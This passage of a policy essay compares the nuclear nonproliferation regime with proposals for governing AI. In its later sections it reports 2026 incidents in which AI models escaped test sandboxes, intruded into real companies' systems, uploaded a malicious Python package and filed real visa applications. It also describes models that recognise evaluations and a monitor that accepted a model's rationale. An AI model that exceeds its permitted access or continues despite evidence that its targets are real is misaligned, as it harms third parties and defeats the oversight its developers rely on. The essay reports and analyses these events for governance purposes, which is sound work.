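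The major powers agreed in all five successful cases, but this explains less than it seems to, because none of these rules could have been adopted without their consent. It is more useful to ask why they consented.

Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that neither superpower could let only its own allies have the bomb. If the United States allowed its allies to build one, the Soviet Union would allow its allies to do the same. Neither side would gain much, and both would lose influence over their allies, so they were better off stopping everyone. This explains well why they could cooperate in 1968 and 1975 despite their rivalry. It explains the timing less well, since they had the same interest while they were deadlocked over West Germany.

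That shared interest may now be weaker. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, says that Russia and China have become more willing to tolerate proliferation in some cases. It also says that governments now let unrelated conflicts into the treaty's meetings more often.

Several reforms came closer in time to the last holdout's change of position than to the warning. The suppliers adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply about 13 months after France signalled it would accept them, but almost 18 years after India's test. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the central wording of the NPT when the United States was ready to give up plans for a jointly owned NATO nuclear force, two years after China's test. A fresh warning can help change a holdout's position, as Iraq probably did with France, but so can a change in the holdout's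 wider foreign policy.

Governments also found it easier to agree on rules that mostly burdened someone else. According to Stewart, Britain wanted the suppliers' talks in 1975 to produce guidelines that every participant could accept, that did not affect its status as a nuclear-weapon state, and that did not burden its nuclear industry unnecessarily. The guidelines of the 1970s applied only to exports to states without nuclear weapons. When the suppliers drew up the dual-use list in the early 1990s, Britain's defence ministry worried that the list could make parts for the country's own nuclear weapons harder to buy.

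Resolution 1540 also fits this explanation, because it demanded most from states without export laws, and most of those had no vote in the Security Council. The Additional Protocol is an exception, because Germany and Japan helped write rules that would apply to their own companies. It still passed, but only slowly and as a voluntary agreement.

The proposals to make leaving the NPT harder failed partly because the states they would have burdened could block them. Shifting the burden to outsiders therefore helps a proposal pass only if those outsiders cannot veto it.

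### Changes that did not need a sudden shock

In 1967 Latin American governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. Brazil had suggested such a zone at the United Nations a month before the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis gave the idea momentum, and governments then negotiated for years without another shock. The treaty went further than the NPT by also forbidding its members to host another country's nuclear weapons.

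According to Asterisk, such zones are appealing because a state that joins one can show its neighbours that it is not seeking the bomb, which gives them less reason to seek it. All 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed, with Cuba the last in 1995.

The states that matter most to a nuclear-free zone may be the slowest to join. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied whether and when the 109 states eligible for such zones ratified the treaties. They found that states were less likely to ratify if they had been in military conflicts or had nuclear-related resources. Brazil and Argentina, which had Latin America's most advanced nuclear programmes, did not bring the region's treaty fully into force for themselves until 1994.

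A deadline in the treaty led to the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995. After an initial term of 25 years, a conference had to decide by majority whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Members extended it indefinitely without a vote. As part of the bargain, they also agreed on stronger reviews of the treaty, a set of disarmament aims that included a test ban by 1996, and a call for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

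Iraq and North Korea had given members recent reasons to value the NPT, but the treaty's 1968 text set the date for deciding whether to extend it. The extension made the treaty permanent but no stricter. The states without nuclear weapons also lost some leverage, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire if the nuclear powers did not disarm.

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that this happened more than five years after the Berlin Wall fell. The treaty's survival therefore cannot depend only on a bargain between the Cold War superpowers.

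### Why the failures have to be counted

Five of the thirteen warnings were followed by a general rule, a success rate of 38%. Studying only the five rules in the table could make warnings seem more reliable than this, because a warning preceded each rule. Even 38% may be too high, because the list contains only warnings that officials or historians later recognised. It probably omits clues that one analyst saw but nobody followed up.

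Warnings are also so frequent that a reform could follow one by coincidence. There were thirteen in 62 years, or about one every five years, so almost any reform would have a warning in the few years before it. Showing that the warning caused the reform takes closer evidence, such as documents in which officials give it as their reason, or a rule that fits the gap it exposed. There is strong evidence of this kind for the inspection reforms after Iraq, but not for the suppliers' decision to meet again in March 1991.

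In seven cases, a warning did not lead to tighter rules. Rules were also tightened without a warning, since the 1995 extension followed a timetable and the IAEA's safeguards rules of the 1960s grew out of trade. A warning can still make reform more likely when the governments that could block it are already close to agreeing.

### Did the treaty hold states back?

The rules may have limited the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were slow and incomplete. SWP counts more than 20 states that have considered getting the bomb since 1970, of which only India, Pakistan and North Korea have it today. Israel built its first device earlier, and South Africa gave its weapons up. A year after India's test, the CIA listed ten potential new nuclear powers, according to Asterisk. That forecast failed, but this is weak evidence that the rules worked, because the CIA may have overestimated how many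 governments wanted a bomb.

Supporters of the NPT say that inspections make cheating riskier, and that companies running nuclear power plants have an interest in keeping their governments within the rules. Sceptics reply that states join because they don't want nuclear weapons anyway, so the treaty doesn't cause their restraint.

Statistical research has not settled whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduced proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* covers 13 studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. It describes a 2016 article by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, as the most advanced attempt so far to measure the treaty's effect.

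Fuhrmann and Lupu treated each country in each year as one observation. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, given its other characteristics, and then compared otherwise similar observations in which one country had joined and the other had not. They estimated that a country's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

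Matching is necessary because a simple comparison can show a large gap between members and non-members even if the treaty does nothing. Suppose 10 of 100 states want the bomb. Eight of them stay outside the treaty, along with 12 states that do not want the bomb, and the other two join with the remaining 78. Then 8 of the 20 non-members (40%) seek a bomb, compared with 2 of the 80 members (2.5%), even though the treaty has had no effect.

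Fuhrmann and Lupu could match states only on things they could measure. A government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it, so some of the original problem probably remains. They tested for this and found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. Other difficulties include the small number of states that have built a bomb and uncertainty about when secret programmes began, so reclassifying one case can change a result.

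The treaty may also have influenced states that never joined, for instance by making nuclear weapons less respectable everywhere. Comparing members with non-members would miss that effect and so understate the treaty's influence. On balance, the evidence suggests that the NPT helped, but the whole gap between 6.65% and 1.14% should not be attributed to it.

CSIS notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This success is narrow, because North Korea separated some plutonium while it was a member and tested its first device after it left.

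### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

Saunders and colleagues report Miller's finding that American sanctions stopped a nuclear weapons programme already under way in only 3 of 22 cases, about 14%.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this figure leaves out most of the effect. After Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, governments that relied on American trade, aid or troops had a strong reason not to start a weapons programme. Those that started one anyway mostly had little to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed. Fuhrmann compares this to speeding fines, which may work best by deterring people from speeding in the first place.

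Miller supports the argument with data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with the cases of South Korea and Taiwan. Both depended heavily on the United States and had begun their programmes before Congress passed its sanctions laws. They did not expect to be punished, and they gave way when Washington pressured them.

Jayita Sarkar objects that American policy had too many exceptions, such as Carter's fuel shipments to India and Reagan's tolerance of Pakistan, to count as a general threat. This weakens Miller's claim that the United States opposed proliferation everywhere. It weakens the argument about deterrence less, because an ally that depended on the United States could not be sure of being the next exception.

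Macdonald's objection is harder to answer. The sanctions laws came at about the same time as the suppliers' guidelines, so it is difficult to tell which discouraged a given state. Fuhrmann adds that some of the effect Miller finds after 1976 could come from the NPT, which entered into force only in 1970.

CNAS (2019), another Washington research institute, stresses that for the threat of sanctions to work, a government must also believe it can avoid them by giving up the bomb. It says the United States has damaged that belief through its treatment of Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya.

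The treaty and the threat of sanctions may also reinforce each other. Kaplow (2015) finds that when a state seeks nuclear weapons, how likely other governments are to take costly action depends partly on which nuclear agreements it has joined. They treat its memberships as a sign of what it wants and whether pressure would work.

### Centrifuges without imports

A more basic challenge to export controls comes from *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), which argues that nearly every state could now make a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. Kemp, a nuclear engineer who once advised the State Department, examined about 20 centrifuge programmes and drew on formerly secret American and British studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he concluded that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very few technical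 staff and resources.

Kemp says in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview that the technology was once a barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering caught up. A state still has to be able to run a research programme, which Libya could not do and Iraq may have struggled to do.

This is strong evidence that export controls cannot stop a competent and patient government for ever, but weaker evidence that they are useless. Pakistan and Iran both bought centrifuge technology abroad, presumably because it was quicker than developing their own, so controls could still have delayed them. Purchases also leave evidence that other countries can find, as Pakistan's orders for inverters did. But very tight controls may push a government to make everything at home, where other countries are less likely to notice.

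Kemp's research also weakens the case that few states have nuclear weapons because the weapons are hard to build. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but never built weapons. Kemp thinks most states in this position value their economic and security ties more than a bomb, and recommends addressing the reasons governments want one.

### Alliances and politics at home

The United States gave many governments less reason to want nuclear weapons by promising to defend them. Bell et al. (2023) describe how it combined alliances, arms transfers and troops abroad with sanctions and civil nuclear cooperation. For West Germany and South Korea, American protection was probably worth more than anything the NPT offered, and Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection.

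Alliances explain less about states that did not rely on American protection. Argentina and Brazil gave up their rival programmes after civilian governments replaced military ones, and they agreed to inspect each other before either joined the NPT. South Africa's leaders dismantled its bombs once the outside threat had faded. In these cases, the treaty and its inspectors mainly helped governments prove they had given up their programmes, which they had decided to do for other reasons.

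The rules probably mattered most to governments that were undecided about building nuclear weapons, depended on foreign trade or protection, and could not be sure of keeping a programme secret. They mattered much less to North Korea, which was prepared to accept isolation. It is hard to separate the effect of the rules from that of American protection, because many NPT members were also under American protection for most of the treaty's history.

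That is now changing for some of them. SWP reports that politicians in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany are discussing whether their countries might need nuclear options that do not depend on the United States or France. South Korea and Japan are debating this publicly too, and Washington now allows South Korea to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for civilian purposes. As of August 2026, SWP knew of no American ally that had decided to build a bomb. If one does so because it no longer trusts American protection, while the treaty and its inspections remain in place, that will suggest that the protection did more than the treaty and inspections to keep allies from building bombs.

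## What the nuclear record suggests for AI

In a 2023 article in Asterisk magazine, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear policy, drew three lessons from nuclear history for people trying to manage the risks of AI. The first was that "we should not despair if initial rules and regulations appear too weak", because rules can become stronger with time, "assuming sufficient warning signs". Strengthening the nuclear rules had taken three decades and warnings such as India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. His other two lessons were that regulators need to find the choke points and that norms matter.

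Robichaud says only that rules can get stronger, and that this depends on warnings. *Case Study*, Von Knebel's review of IAEA safeguards, which ends with lessons for AI standards, goes further. It quotes Robichaud and adds that "lock-in effects are minimal" and that the IAEA improved its system without strong opposition. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the record. France blocked full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply from 1975 until 1991, and Germany and Japan resisted parts of the Additional Protocol. Some early choices also remain in place. States can still leave the NPT on three months' notice, and the 1971 limits on routine inspections still apply.

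The more cautious version is better supported. Nuclear rules did get stricter, but only five of the thirteen warnings led to a stricter general rule. The condition about warnings is harder to apply to AI, because AI warnings would have to show something that nuclear warnings did not.

### What an AI warning would have to show

When governments negotiated the NPT, they had known since 1945 what a nuclear weapon could do to a city. Most later warnings revealed that a state was evading the rules or that the rules had a gap. Governments argued about who was to blame and what to do, but they agreed that the weapons were dangerous.

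The worst harms people fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes human control, have not happened. A warning about AI would therefore have to show both that the harm is realistic and which rule is missing. Robichaud compares AI with nuclear science in the 1930s, when scientists could see the potential for harm but nobody knew what form it might take. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reject the comparison partly because they saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk.

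Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, thinks people exaggerate this contrast. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich says it is too simple to claim that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people involved at the time thought they could not stop the spread, and the first international nuclear authority took over a decade to create. The failure of the Baruch Plan supports this view. Still, Hiroshima settled one argument for later negotiators that people negotiating about AI are still having.

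An AI counterpart to India's test might be a public demonstration that settles a dispute about what AI can do, such as a model disabling a realistic copy of a power grid without human help. The counterpart to Iraq might be a company that secretly trained a dangerous model in an undeclared data centre. The counterpart to uranium particles on a cotton swab would be a log of a model doing something its developers had forbidden. Logs are probably the most likely early evidence, but also the easiest to explain away.

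Governments could also look for danger deliberately by testing models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that governments do not need to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, because independent tests will provide evidence. A test could measure, for example, how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon.

But such tests are less conclusive than nuclear inspections. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy in research Rost cites, and change their behaviour. Von Knebel sees a parallel in Iraq, which met all of the IAEA's inspection goals while secretly working on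 a bomb.

### What could carry over

The slow drafting of the Additional Protocol suggests that having a proposal ready before a warning event can save years. There are many proposals for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Some of them describe 1944 to 1951 as a brief period when governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed extreme, such as international ownership of nuclear plants. A crisis over AI could make governments similarly open to such ideas for a short time. Most of the nuclear proposals from that period still failed, so having a good draft ready does not guarantee that governments will adopt it.

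Incident reporting is another candidate, partly because governments can require it without agreeing on how dangerous AI could become. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) suggests copying the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which shares information in a nuclear emergency and lets countries ask for help. Hatz describes a proposal that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report. Otherwise a company would decide just after an embarrassing event.

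Belfield argues for starting small, citing how the IAEA's powers grew from its limited first safeguards. Belfield imagines an International AI Agency that grows out of government testing institutes, then sets common standards, checks whether companies follow them and eventually inspects data centres.

The IAEA's powers, however, grew fastest when the original text already contained them, as with special inspections. When the agency needed fresh consent, some states refused, and Brazil and Egypt still do. This suggests that an AI agreement that includes a right to inspect, even one that nobody expects to use for years, would be easier to tighten than one that leaves inspection for later. The European Union's AI Act does something similar for one of its technical limits, which the European Commission can update without full approval from the European Parliament (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and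 colleagues, 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*).

### Chips as a bottleneck

That limit concerns computing power, which Robichaud thinks is the most likely choke point for AI, as fissile material is for bombs. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through specialised chips, and the number of calculations is a rough guide to the model's capability. Belfield puts the number at 2 × 10²¹ for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which is 10,000 times as many. Another jump of that size may be possible by 2030. Training such a model would be hard to hide, because it would take tens of millions of today's chips and about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses.

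Few companies can make AI chips. By Belfield's count, each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, also thinks computing is much easier to monitor than nuclear supply. There is only one TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, and one ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

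However, the amount of computing that matters keeps changing. The plutonium needed for a bomb has changed fairly little since 1945, but better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer calculations. Suppose a law covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, and better methods halve the number needed for a given ability every year. Three years later, a developer could match a model that is just inside the law today with:

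10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ calculations

The new model would be just as capable, but the law would not cover it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel adjust the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less computing than before. This would keep the law up to date, but each cut would bring more developers under it. Brundage expects inspectors could track the ten largest data centres but would have much more trouble tracking the largest thousand.

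### IAEA tools, one by one

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, both supported the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Much of the debate since has been about whether anyone could copy the whole institution. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) instead looks for an AI equivalent for each of 24 IAEA tools, and assesses how hard each equivalent would be technically, whether it needs several governments, who would want it and how soon it could start.

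Krawec discusses three tools in detail. The most feasible is a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and each analyst spends five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without asking any government or company. Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible, because AI companies already publish "system cards" on their new models' abilities and risks and could add incidents or the results of outside tests. A full list of the hardware in each data centre is the least feasible, because it requires an authority with the power to demand one.

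The easiest of these tools would detect the least. A public database can record only what someone has revealed. A hardware list is the closest of the three to nuclear accounting and has the same weakness, because a company could leave a whole data centre off it.

Other proposals focus on the hardware itself. Belfield describes one in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an unreported training run. Auditors would learn whether a chip was in use but not what it was calculating, which should reassure companies worried about their secrets. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to build limits into the chips so that a large cluster could shut itself down if it exceeded the threshold. They acknowledge that some of this technology is not ready.

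In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examine four security arrangements besides the IAEA. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and it failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme, which defectors later exposed. By contrast, the START I treaty allowed American and Russian inspectors to stay around the clock at certain facilities in each other's country. Wasil and colleagues conclude that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification.

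Constant monitoring may suit AI better than inspection visits. Wasil notes that inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty can begin a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of giving notice. No one could clean every uranium particle out of a building in that time, but an AI developer could stop a training run and delete the files.

| Nuclear tool | Proposed AI version | Source | Who has to agree | Main weakness |
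|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | The same, for models and chips | Krawec | Nobody | Misses secret work |
| Voluntary reports | Incidents and test results | Krawec | Companies | Companies choose what to report |
| Inventory of nuclear material | List of chips in each data centre | Krawec | An authority that can compel companies | Misses undeclared data centres |
| Cameras and seals | Coded challenges to random chips | Belfield | Governments and data centre operators | Does not show what a chip is calculating |
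| Safeguards as a condition of supply | Advanced chips only for states with certified regulation | Belfield | Chip-exporting states | Weak if another supplier appears |
| No close equivalent | Limits built into the chips | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chipmakers and governments | Partly undeveloped |

### Objections to the comparison

Afina and Lewis object that AI is essentially software. Inspectors can detect tiny traces of uranium, but software leaves no such traces, and anyone can copy it once it is public. Belfield replies that this is true of the finished model but not of training, which takes enormous amounts of equipment and power. That answer holds until someone steals or publishes a model, because others can then run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. The closest nuclear parallel is the Khan network's electronic weapon designs. Inspectors could not count those either, but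 the designs were useless without fissile material. Controls on chips would therefore have to come with much better protection against model theft.

Another difference is that private companies lead the development of AI, while governments controlled most of the risky nuclear technology in the 1950s. Hatz finds this objection to the nuclear comparison in several of the works reviewed. It applies more to an international agency than to national law, because a government can force a company to open a building, but the IAEA cannot force a government to. Belfield expects that regulators would need to watch only five to ten of the largest companies. It is less clear whether governments will want to restrain companies that give them an advantage over rival countries.

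Robichaud acknowledges that his own comparison is imperfect because nuclear inspectors know what they are looking for, while there is no agreement on which uses of AI are unsafe, and a civilian system could be as dangerous as a military one. Röhrlich replies that the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was not obvious either. Governments negotiated it, and most proliferation crises were arguments over where it lay. India, for example, called its 1974 test peaceful. Even so, nuclear negotiators could define a worrying quantity of material in kilograms. AI has no equivalent unit, and computing power is a poor substitute because it measures an input to a model rather than what the model can do.

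The hardest objection to an "IAEA for AI" is that the IAEA cannot enforce its findings. Brundage, who supports the idea, wrote while Iran was under attack that almost nobody doubted the agency's main conclusions, yet "bombs are still falling". Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips depend on compliance, so that suppliers could penalise a state without waiting for the Security Council. This might work while a few allied countries dominate production. But Hatz notes that critics see such supplier clubs as a way to divide the world into those with the technology and those without. Exporters of nuclear technology have faced the same complaint since 1975.

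Afina and Lewis would rather borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical products before companies sell them. Rost, who compares several systems of oversight, rates the FDA as strong at correcting problems because it can order changes to products already on the market. Rost rates the IAEA lower, partly because of the NPT's withdrawal clause and Security Council vetoes. But a review before sale would not necessarily stop a model from causing harm while its developer is still testing it.

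### Eighteen months is five doublings

AI may also be moving too fast for this kind of gradual tightening. Eighteen months passed between India's test and the suppliers' agreement on their guidelines. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of task that AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and counts the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that rate:

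18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings, and 2⁵ = 32

METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. Thirty-two times that is 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

This calculation is not a forecast. The same calculation over 65 months, the median wait before a nuclear rule took effect, gives 18 doublings and tasks that would take one person more than 3,500 years, which is not a useful guide to AI in 2032. METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, and a model that can do tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times as dangerous.

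The calculation does show how much AI could change while governments negotiate a rule, which could be out of date before anyone signed it. Nuclear technology changed little between May 1974 and November 1975, so the suppliers' guidelines still fitted the trade they were meant to control. Brundage also warns that AI "breakout times" might be far shorter than the year the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed for. Some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds, although Brundage stresses that nobody knows.

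Governments do not always need 18 months, however. The suppliers took that long mainly because France had to agree, and a country regulating its own companies needs no such consent. The Security Council took only 17 days to pass its 2001 law on terrorist financing. Some rules, such as a duty to report incidents, also work just as well after five doublings, provided they do not depend on a fixed measure of ability. Brundage suggests that inspectors could use AI themselves to keep up, if they can trust it.

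### The intrusions of 2026

Events in 2026 partly test whether warnings about AI lead to rules. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the breach, published in August, showed that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping from tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

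OpenAI's disclosure led its rival Anthropic to begin a review of 141,006 of its own test runs two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each case, Anthropic had asked the model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake.

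The model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site where most Python programmers get their software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. The earliest of these incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents either.

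In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It also changed its explanation. In July it had said the intrusions were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which seemed to believe everything they attacked was simulated. Researchers then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer hints that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

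Anthropic also found that one of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. That is a bad sign for using AI to inspect AI. But the company found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done or to pursue a goal beyond the task. It agreed to let METR investigate independently.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a later case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August after deliberately giving Mythos 5 internet access for a test. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice form had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US State Department website.

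No serious harm has been reported from these events, but they exposed gaps in the rules, so they were warning events like the nuclear ones. They resemble Romania's disclosure in 1992 more than the discoveries in Iraq, because the companies responsible supplied most of the evidence themselves. This makes the basic facts harder to dispute, but it also means that outsiders know mainly what the companies looked for and chose to publish.

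Accounts already differ somewhat on what the warning was. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, says the failures came from faulty test environments and that companies could have prevented them by following security standards that are years old. This fits Anthropic's open connection well but OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI's models found a new flaw and used it to get out. If Thallam is right, governments mostly need to enforce ordinary security, but if Anthropic's later analysis is right, they also need some way to check how models behave when security fails.

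### What governments did about it

American politicians responded quickly, mostly with proposals. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure and describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The bill would also make companies report incidents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026). Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the sponsors had probably begun earlier, despite the headline's claim that the incident sparked it. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 1 October 2026) describes another bill, which would make companies criminally and civilly liable when their AI agents hack someone.

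After the visa applications became public, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A few days later it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

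By early December, no new binding rule had clearly followed from the intrusions. Neither bill appears to have become law, and officials had said that companies "must" disclose incidents but at the time had not worked out how. California already had a law, SB 53, which Rost describes as the first to require incident reports for the most advanced models. But it covers only reporting and does not let the state block a model's release.

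It is too early to call this a failure. Less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and a response as slow as the one to India's test would not arrive until January 2028. The incidents did lead to more disclosure, since OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find intrusions it might otherwise have missed. But most of the information came out because companies chose to look for it and publish it.

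Britain has made the main international proposal. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" (*We need to draw a line in the sand*). It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that a British law on AI should wait until countries agree on international principles, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

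The compact's parts on disclosure and independent checks would address what went wrong in 2026. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so the compact could end up as weak as its least willing member wants. There was the same worry about the suppliers' talks in 1975. The burden would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, whose governments are both in the G20. The nuclear suppliers had an easier task because their rules mostly restricted countries outside the talks.

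### Waiting for warnings or acting first

There are good reasons to wait. Rules written early may focus on the wrong thing, as the 1971 safeguards did by concentrating on declared material. Robichaud thinks that AI promises enormous benefits and that blocking all further development would be undesirable even if it were possible. Afina and Lewis warn that moving too fast to control AI could also do harm.

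But some rules have to be in place before the warning events, or those events may go unnoticed. For two decades the IAEA did not look for undeclared sites, and it found none. The intrusions of 2026 went unnoticed for months because nobody was checking the logs closely enough. A duty to keep records, search them and report what turns up would make later warnings more likely to reach people who can act on them. It would be a small burden if AI proves safer than many people fear.

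Governments that wait for a warning are also assuming that it will be survivable. India's test killed nobody, and inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme before it had produced a bomb. Nobody knows whether the first clear evidence of a catastrophic danger from AI would be as harmless, and it might come from the disaster that governments were trying to prevent.

More expensive measures, such as limits on training, are harder to justify in advance. Governments could decide now which test result or type of incident would trigger them. They would then have less to negotiate after a warning, much as the snapback of sanctions on Iran needed no new vote in favour. Belfield describes a step in this direction, taken at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Governments there planned to identify the points at which AI's risks would become severe, and sixteen companies promised to publish their own thresholds.

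Such thresholds are useful only if the companies they restrain cannot change them when they become inconvenient. Rost notes that Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025 in ways that some outside observers thought weakened it, and that no external body had the power to object.
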